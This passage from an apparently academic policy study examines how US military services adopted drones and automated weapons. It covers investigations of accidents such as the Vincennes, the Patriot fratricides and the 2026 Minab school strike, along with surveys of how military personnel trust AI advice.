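Spinetta, an F-15 pilot who had also held a drone command, worked from official biographies, selection rules and budget announcements, which are better evidence of the pattern than of the motive. The Air Force had first staffed its drone units partly with pilots who had failed medical tests and with people who had not volunteered, so their promotion rates might have been low even if the promotion boards had been fair. But weak candidates do not explain the flying-hours rule. Spinetta also points to cuts in drone purchases, such as the halving of planned orders for the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, from 48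 a year to 24. These cuts are weaker evidence, because the whole defense budget was under pressure.

In 2011, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the Air Force to improve drone officers' chances of promotion, and Congress later required a plan. Drone pilots' promotion rates had risen by 2019, according to a GAO report that Lee cites. This fits Stephen Rosen's view of promotion paths, but a defense secretary and Congress had to act before such a path began to open. Specialists in testing AI for misalignment would be a much smaller group than drone pilots, and no war so far has made them indispensable.

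### Beliefs, usefulness and the X-47B

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States built up expensive, remotely controlled aircraft instead of large stocks of missiles, mines and cheap drones. At a Hoover Institution event that March, Schneider called service identity "the number one reason". Where identity gave officers little guidance about a new technology, they relied on two beliefs. They believed that warfare advances in sudden revolutions that reward whoever adopts the right technology first, and that Americans will support a war only if few Americans die in it.

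Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office with little money, spread the idea of military revolutions by teaching it to officers and academics who later rose to influential jobs. The belief about casualties came from officers' own experience in Vietnam, and Macdonald thinks it lasted better for that reason. The two researchers attribute the Air Force's interest in drones partly to its insecurity as the youngest service before the Space Force, which made it eager to claim new missions in the air.

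*The Hand Behind Unmanned* traces how beliefs spread from person to person and eventually shape budgets. In his review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Wes Hutto finds this causal process somewhat ambiguous. The champions the book describes succeed mainly when a war creates demand for what they promote, so the war may deserve more of the credit. A reviewer in Studies in Intelligence (2026) objects that the book hardly mentions the CIA, which did much to develop the Predator. Comparing the CIA with the services would have been a good test of the book's argument, since the agency wanted the same drone and had no comparable tradition of piloted combat to protect.

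*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) gives more weight to practical usefulness. Grant, an Air Force officer, used documents and interviews to reconstruct the decisions in ten Air Force and Navy programs. The services tended to adopt a drone when it solved a military problem that nothing else solved and had steady funding. Ideas and culture strengthened or weakened the case for a drone but did not decide it alone. The sample is small and includes no Army programs. Treating usefulness as a rival explanation to identity is also somewhat circular, because a service helps decide which military problems need solving.

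The Navy's X-47B shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. In 2013 this jet drone landed on an aircraft carrier, which is difficult even for human pilots. The Navy had built it as a demonstrator and planned a separate drone for regular use. Officials argued for years over whether the new drone should mainly watch ships and coasts or attack well-defended targets. In 2016 the Navy settled on a drone that refuels other aircraft, so the X-47B had no armed successor.

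Schneider and Macdonald attribute this outcome to a technology that did not fit the service's identity and had no champion inside it. They consider the Navy's identity the hardest to change, and Schneider adds that its carrier, surface and submarine officers compete mostly with one another. A tanker helps crewed fighters fly farther, while an attack drone might replace some of them. But the Navy also had a practical need for the tanker, because it was using some of its fighters to refuel others and a drone could take over that work. Grant's two conditions would therefore also favor the tanker. Michael Horowitz, who moderated the Hoover event, said there that the Navy had never had a program of record for an armed drone. A long run of such decisions is better evidence that identity influenced the Navy than the X-47B alone.

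### Shadow drones and Apache helicopters

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes an Army program that went wrong in a different way. Beginning in 2014, the Army put Shadow reconnaissance drones and Apache attack helicopters in the same squadrons. The idea came from a task force in Iraq that had paired Apaches with several kinds of drone in 2006. One of its commanders said the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. But the task force had chosen its aircraft to suit each mission and kept changing its equipment. The later program used only the Shadow, an aging drone, partly because it was familiar and partly to make up for the retirement of a scout helicopter.

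The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls were poorly integrated into the cockpit, and the helicopter crews were already busy. Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, and one company commander explained that they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, said that infantry units had found the same drone valuable in its older, more limited role. This suggests that the problem lay mainly in the new pairing with Apaches, although from outside it might have looked like pilots' prejudice against drones.

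The favorable reports continued anyway. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to raise concerns. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Army papers still praised the pairing in 2024, months after the Army had announced that it would end the program. The program ended in 2025, after costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

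Steckler's experience adds detail that an outsider would probably have missed, but the account is one officer's view, supported by a few interviews, and a frustrated participant may remember the failures best. The gap between the reports and what units did is harder to dismiss, because leaving equipment at home is a serious and visible choice. The gap also resembles the reporting problem that Scott Sagan found in the nuclear forces. If reports on AI systems go through the same chain, officials in Washington may read that a system works well after the troops have stopped using it.

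Organizational identity may have contributed to the Army's choice of the Shadow. In 2016 the head of the Army's aviation center, Major General Michael Lundy, warned that too many drones would "start taking away from manned platforms." In Steckler's view, the Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters and never asked what they could do in a central role.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, small drones that dive into their targets. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

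Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted results from Replicator without "new bureaucracy", so the program had no budget line and used money that already belonged to the services. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that this gave the services control over how the program bought things. The services required the team to use existing contracts, which favored products already available through them. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers deciding may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. After they picked the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another managed its explosive.

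The funding arrangement made it hard for anyone on the Replicator team to buy something the services did not want, but the evidence does not prove that the services chose the Switchblade to protect their favorite programs. An officer with a two-year deadline might sensibly prefer a drone already in production, and American factories could not make cheap drones in large numbers. Two interviews are too few to establish how much each cause mattered.

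The Pentagon had tried nearly the opposite arrangement in the 1990s. From 1993 to 1998, the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office controlled the money for all the services' reconnaissance aircraft, including more than $1 billion a year that had belonged to the Air Force. It helped get the Predator into service and brought another large drone, Global Hawk, close to adoption. But it never delivered the battlefield drone that was arguably its top priority, and it made enemies in the services and Congress. Ehrhard concluded that a service will not make a weapon work if others designed it without the service's help. He was not neutral on whether the Air Force should keep its budget, but the fact that the office lasted only five years supports his conclusion.

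A Pentagon office for AI safety would face a version of the dilemma that Drezner described for new offices. If the services funded the office, each could steer its work, but if it had its own budget, the services might ignore the results of its tests. Authority to stop a program would make those results harder to ignore. The reconnaissance office had something close to that authority because it controlled budgets, but its opponents eventually persuaded the Pentagon to close it.

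### Which dangers drew attention

Danger to aircrew drew attention early. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and in October 1962 a missile killed another U-2 pilot over Cuba. Whitmore notes that heavy investment in reconnaissance drones began only when political leaders made the safety of personnel a priority. These flights put pilots in physical danger and exposed presidents to embarrassment if a pilot was captured. Removing the pilot addressed both problems, and it also gave the Air Force something it wanted by letting commanders send aircraft where they would not have risked a crew.

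Crashes mattered most when they threatened a program or a service's reputation. When no one is aboard, the loss is usually financial. The Air Force accepted the Predator even though the Pentagon's testers had found it deficient in reliability, documentation and support for pilot training. It then spent millions of dollars helping the manufacturer meet Air Force standards. Fogleman sent experienced pilots to the squadron and said that if the Predator failed, "it won't be because of our pilots." The Air Force sees safe flying as part of its identity, which gave it a reason to fix the Predator's problems. A crash could also do serious damage to a program. DarkStar, a stealthy drone, crashed on its second test flight in 1996, took more than two years to fly again, and lost its funding in January 1999. Engineers working on its competitor, Global Hawk, were well aware of how that crash had hurt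 the DarkStar program.

The Air Force responded more slowly to the strain on drone crews. Drone squadrons fought continuously from bases at home, without the breaks from combat that other Air Force units get. *Flipping the Script*, an article published by From Balloons to Drones, describes a 2015 Air Force study that found these continuous operations hurt morale more than anything else. By then the Predator had been flying armed missions for about 14 years. The study dealt with retention as well as morale, which suggests that the Air Force acted when tired crews became a threat to its supply of pilots. *Flipping the Script* argues that drone squadrons still need breaks from combat.

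Jamming endangers the troops who depend on a drone, since an enemy who blocks its radio link or satellite navigation can make it useless. Engineers have known this for decades, and Ehrhard mentions the need for jam-resistant links in his account of the early drones. Yet the Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the jamming there. Ukrainian soldiers suffered the consequences, and their experience did more than American tests to reveal the weakness. Ukraine responded by steering some drones through fiber-optic cables, which an enemy can't jam. Steckler also describes a case in which the Air Force was more concerned than Congress. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire Global Hawk and spend the money on a drone better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees, unhappy with its replacement plans, have repeatedly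 stopped it.

The Predator's unencrypted video is a harder case for theories of service interest, because it put the military's own troops and operations at risk. The drone sent some of its video without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch, and an enemy who sees what a drone is watching can hide or move. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded the video with software that cost as little as $26, and that American officials had known of the weakness since the Bosnian conflict in the 1990s. Officials had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Wired reported in October 2012 that more than half of the Predators and Reapers still lacked full encryption and that work to encrypt them would continue until 2014.

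The military therefore took more than 15 years to fix a flaw whose solution was well understood. The delay fits the prediction that officers discount risks whose remedies reduce performance, because encryption would have made it harder to share video with troops who had simple receivers, and officers valued that sharing highly. Another explanation is that officials had rushed a demonstration model of the Predator into a war, and the Air Force inherited its design along with many other problems. The weakness became urgent only after recordings were found on militants' laptops and the press reported the discovery. Engineers who find a similar flaw in a military AI system may also be told that enemies lack the skill to exploit it.

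The military responded most clearly to publicity about civilian deaths. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first described it as a successful strike on a terrorist threat. The New York Times then published evidence that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the mistake. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan that assigned staff and set up a center to reduce civilian harm. Earlier strikes had also killed civilians, so the difference was probably the public evidence and Austin's response to it.

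Commanders did restrain strikes before that scandal. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The wars differed in many ways, so the longer wait is a poor measure of concern for civilians. Still, it delayed attacks on real enemies, and the military accepted those delays for years. Hegseth has since called such rules of engagement "overbearing", so civilians' protection may depend as much on who is defense secretary as on what the services want.

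## Investigations of accidents with automated weapons

When an automated weapon kills the wrong people, the military usually has to investigate. Investigators question the crew and collect old test results, so their reports can show whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand and what happened to any warnings. The public record is fairly detailed for two sets of American accidents, in 1988 and 2003, but much less detailed for a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, which officials have mostly discussed with reporters anonymously.

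### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 approached. The ship's Aegis combat system used computers to track aircraft, help classify them and pair weapons with targets. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

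Aegis had measured the airliner's altitude correctly, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Machine Failing* (2024). The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The screens did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on scratch paper, during a battle. Someone may also have mistaken the airliner's distance, which was shrinking, for its altitude. Aegis gives each aircraft it tracks a number, and it may have switched the airliner to a new one and given the old one to a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received data on a plane that was descending.

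In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for a better display. He had served on ships with forerunners of the system during the Vietnam War. He wanted an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, and recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it. His managers reasonably objected that the screen had little room, that operators already had a lot to read, and that the shape of the radar beam could muddle the calculation. His supervisor also told him that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator.

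GAO's auditors had separately found weaknesses in the testing of Aegis. They finished their interviews in March 1988, before the accident, and published their report three weeks after it. Some tests took place at a land site that could not fire missiles and used a different version of the system from the one on ships. Crews could also predict roughly when and from where mock attacks would come. Four years after the accident, Newsweek reporters wrote that the Navy could not risk failing its sea trials because Congress might stop paying for Aegis. That would be a clear case of budget interests weakening a test, but the claim comes from a magazine investigation, and evidence from the Navy's own files would make it much stronger.

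The Pentagon's first account made shooting down the Iranian Airbus look more reasonable than it was. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, compared the early statements of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
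|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 miles per hour | 400 to 475 miles per hour |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Crowe's claim that the plane was diving matched what the crew had reported, so he may simply have believed them.

Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The investigation mostly blamed errors by people under stress. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci's approval memo, printed with Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, and nobody was disciplined. Ding notes that the 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built Aegis.

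But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci also announced psychological tests for operators and changes to the displays of approaching targets. The Pentagon therefore recognized a problem with the part of the system that Jaffe had complained about, even though the investigators did not ask why RCA had built it that way. One possible reason is self-protection. Ding cites C. W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents, for the view that such boards avoid the design process because the officers on them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. The investigators may also have lacked time, since Fogarty submitted the report 25 days after the shootdown.

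### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. On March 23 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and hit it, but no one was hurt. About a week after that, a battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

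Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results to operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. They classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. Patriot radars operating close together could also produce false missile tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied one battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some of the incoming missiles its operators saw "didn't exist at all in time and space".

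The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board thought the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very accurate system could therefore be a serious danger to friendly pilots. For example, if it misidentified one friendly aircraft in every million observations, three million observations would produce three false targets.

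Estimates of the share of Patriot engagements that involved friendly fire depend on which incidents are counted. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share at 18 percent, which matches two shootdowns in 11 engagements. Ding's figure is 25 percent, or three in 12, because it includes the F-16 incident.

The warnings were clearer than they had been for the Vincennes. In the system called identification friend or foe (IFF), transponders on friendly aircraft reply to coded radio signals from the ground. The version in use had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found enough support to fix it. The Army had also found in operational tests that Patriot could misidentify aircraft as radar-seeking missiles, but it neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training.

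In its own briefing on the incidents, the Army cited a weakness in Patriot officers, who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and become less skilled at keeping track of other aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This fits Allison's idea that organizations prepare for a few standard scenarios. The physicist Theodore Postol was more critical of the system. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that he saw no reason to fire at any airplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded.

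Some of the strongest criticism of Patriot's design came from inside the Army. The general who ran its air defense center asked the Army Research Laboratory to study human performance alongside the official inquiry. The laboratory's researchers first examined whether operators had been alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development, they warned against blaming operators too much and pointed to faulty early concepts that had become expensive to correct. Internal investigators therefore do not always protect their organization, at least when a senior officer asks them a broad question.

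By December 2004 the U.S. Army reported that it had improved Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. The board wanted the Army to also give operators more control, and the Pentagon to fix IFF and improve communication between air defense systems.

Sound military judgment explains some of this history. Commanders feared that Iraqi missiles would carry chemical warheads, and none of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged did any damage. Military judgment explains less well why IFF went unrepaired, because a better way to identify friendly aircraft would not have weakened missile defense. A likelier reason is that no single service was responsible for IFF. The Army owned the radars that sent IFF queries, but the transponders that replied were on Air Force, Navy and British aircraft. The pilots at risk were also from outside the Army, so its officers had less reason to prioritize the repair.

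### How hazards survive software development

*Machine Failing* traces accidents like these to the way the military buys software. The traditional method, called the waterfall model, finishes each stage before starting the next. Officials write requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it near the end.

Problems start with the requirements, which officials write before anyone has used the software. The people who will use it may have no say. According to Jaffe, the Navy officers who advised RCA were senior managers who had no experience operating such systems, and they discussed the requirements document with the company in one meeting of a few hours. Yet a study of military aviation accidents found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage.

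The contractor then builds what the document specifies. An altitude indicator that the Navy never requested costs money and takes up screen space, and the company can deliver an acceptable product without it. For Aegis, a Pentagon software standard also restricted how much designers and users could work together to revise the specifications.

Users discover the hazard in late tests, when much of the software already depends on the original design. Fixing it would mean redoing finished work and delaying delivery, so officials may decide to field the system anyway. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. According to Hawley, the Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money on it.

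The crew must then work around the flaw. If one of them misreads a screen, investigators find a human error and software that met all its requirements, so they can truthfully report that the software worked.

A fault can remain in a weapon even after engineers have written a fix. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a missile because of a timing error, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but they did not make it a priority because they doubted crews would run the system for long without restarting it.

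### Complexity, operator error and the buying process

Ding compares this explanation with the two theories that Scott Sagan applied to nuclear near-accidents: normal accidents theory, which emphasizes complexity, and high reliability theory, which emphasizes training and safety culture. Ding objects that both focus on what happens after a military fields a system, and so leave out the contractors and officials who designed and bought it.

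Ding used process tracing, which means working out what evidence each theory predicts and then looking for it in the history of a case. The best evidence for his theory would be a known hazard that did not come from complexity and that better training could not have removed. He looked for such hazards in declassified documents, archived discussions among computer safety experts, and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot, he studied a ship collision and an airlift. Other scholars had often attributed the three accidents to complexity or poor training, so they are fairly demanding tests of his theory.

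In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's captain had put the steering system in backup mode, partly because some of its automated functions were hard to understand. In that mode, crew members at different stations could take control, and they became confused about who was steering. High reliability theory generally treats experienced operators' freedom to bypass procedures as a safeguard, but in this case that freedom removed a safeguard. Operators had been disabling the touch screens to avoid accidental rudder movements, and the designers had never consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. It later surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and decided to add physical throttles.

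Ding's example of a better approach is the 2021 Kabul airlift, in which the United States evacuated more than 120,000 people. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development office, which worked with users from the start and made frequent small changes. The number of flights overloaded the software, but the developers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from users. An earlier modernization program, whose contract Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with users a decade later.

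*Machine Failing* makes a convincing case that the buying process contributed to these accidents, but a less convincing one about how much it matters in general. The other theories explain some of the evidence well, since the false tracks from neighboring Patriot radars were hard to predict and the McCain's crew was tired and poorly trained on the system. Three accidents and one success also don't show how many waterfall systems ran safely for decades, or how many projects like Kessel Run failed. Measuring the effect would require accident rates for both kinds of software, preferably in weapons of similar danger. A scheduling error in Kabul might have left a plane without a tanker to refuel it, while an error in Aegis could kill hundreds of people. Ding doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command systems.

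Hindsight is a problem for all these investigations. If a program receives 200 complaints and one concerns the fault that later kills someone, that complaint will look obvious after the accident, but beforehand officials had to pick it out from the rest. GAO's work on Aegis partly avoids this problem because the auditors did their interviews before the shooting. But they were also reviewing five other systems, so their findings gave no reason to expect a disaster on an Aegis ship in particular. The IFF failures are better evidence of neglect, since the same fault had appeared in repeated exercises.

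The victims at Dhahran and on the McCain belonged to the service that had bought the faulty system, so indifference to outsiders cannot fully explain these hazards. Ding does find that interests played a role, but they concerned contracts and careers more than any service's core mission. Established contractors profit from the waterfall model, and many procurement officials spent their careers using it.

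### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. The intended target was apparently a nearby military base, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and a United Nations mission later reported 157.

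American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the software combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and how. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and may have prepared some targets long before.

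In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with outdated information. If that is the whole explanation, the strike might have happened without AI. In September, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 had shown brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding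 gaps in the intelligence.

Both sides could be telling the truth. Researchers have run experiments on how readily military personnel trust automated advice, but the staff at Minab may have relied on a check that nobody had asked Palantir to build. Ding's approach would be to check whether Maven's requirements included warnings about old data. The public accounts do not establish whether they did, and they leave Maven's part in choosing the target unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, which is compatible with that report because a person can approve a recommendation without checking it.

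IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review also cited cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. The Pentagon had expanded that work after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The cuts fit the prediction that attention to civilian harm declines as publicity declines, but Hegseth's open dislike of restrictive rules of engagement may explain them just as well.

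The Pentagon began investigating the Minab school strike in March. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers were holding it until after the November 3 election at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it by late November. It may have wanted to protect intelligence sources during a war, but a delay timed to an election would suggest that political appointees, rather than the services, were responsible.

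Maven became a program of record in March, weeks after the strike, as Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. This gave Maven a secure place in the budget before the Pentagon had told the public whether the software contributed to the strike. Officials may have planned the change before the war, so it does not prove that they ignored what happened in Minab.

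## Surveys and experiments with military personnel

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old data on the site in Minab. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust their software, may have shown this bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice from a machine.

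If military personnel misjudge AI in these ways, a military could neglect some of AI's dangers even without bargaining among its offices. Researchers have therefore studied how soldiers judge AI and whether rank, job or training affects their judgments. They have learned much less about differences between services.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 finished it. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they kept only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

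Participants used the shape of an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the airplane was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

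Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of those rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The algorithm was wrong in only about half of these rounds, so the rates are about twice as high if only rounds with bad advice are counted. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed bad advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

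Cadets also responded more to information about testing than the public did. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Cadets and the public had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent respectively. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from over-trust does not make them more willing to take good advice. But their measure of aversion is doubtful. It counts rounds in which the algorithm was right and the person did not switch answers, and the totals suggest that it includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who identified the airplane correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would then count as averse. The true rates are probably much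 lower and may differ between the groups.

The difference in over-trust is more convincing, but it is hard to attribute to military training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing and gave them good reason to listen to an adviser. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The cadets also knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who made the error. Testing the same cadets at the beginning and end of their training would measure its effect better.

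The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. The reported mistake at Central Command was closer to an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine does not alert them. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Senior officers and younger cadets

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. The military chooses its generals and admirals from such officers. In *Trust but Verify*, his summary for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 gave usable answers and cautions that they do not represent the whole military.

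*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the design, a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's accuracy and the number of civilians killed. For each description, the officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect on trust separately.

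| Change in the description | Effect on average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths, instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

It made no significant difference whether the other country using the technology was an adversary, such as China, or an American ally.

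Civilian deaths affected these officers' answers more than anything else, although no journalist or court was pressing them. The theories of bureaucratic politics predict that militaries will attend to civilian harm mainly under such outside pressure. The result is some evidence that the officers themselves care about the risk, so any neglect of it may have a cause other than their indifference. The evidence is weak because the officers gave up nothing by answering this way and their profession expects them to value civilian lives. They may also have taken "trust" to mean approval of the outcome, since the descriptions included the number of deaths. Lushenko interprets the results as being about strategic decisions, but the question described a technology that Army forces were using in a war.

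The senior officers' answers differed little by rank. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a program for college students who plan to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

The younger group's greater trust could be generational, in which case it may last as they rise through the ranks, or it could come from inexperience and fade. Surveys taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for how the military will judge AI in 2045.

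Researchers have also studied officers in other countries. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers considered largely the same factors as the Americans. Turunen and Keinonen examined Finnish general staff officers' views in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*.

### Ground controllers and crewed aircraft

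A person's job may matter as well, because soldiers who call for air support under fire have different worries from officials who buy aircraft. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them find targets. The survey asked them to choose between crewed aircraft and drones in scenarios with different risks.

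*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage reporting that almost 90 percent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. The share was 63 percent when the danger was high for both the aircrew and the ground troops. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) recounts interviews in which controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack plane than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

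Askonas and Howard blamed unfamiliarity with drones, comparing the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between ten horseless carriages and one horse. But the survey offered little support for that explanation. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) replied that controllers who had worked with drones more than average were only slightly more favorable to them, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31). Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it.

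Anderson and colleagues, a group that included several drone pilots, criticized the survey because respondents had suggested other respondents, so it may have captured the views of a few circles of friends. They also noted that in the battle for Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger-close" to friendly forces, sometimes within 25 meters. Troops would hardly have accepted such strikes if they did not trust the crews. But the troops' choices also depended on which aircraft were available and on the Reaper's small missiles, which suit fighting at close range.

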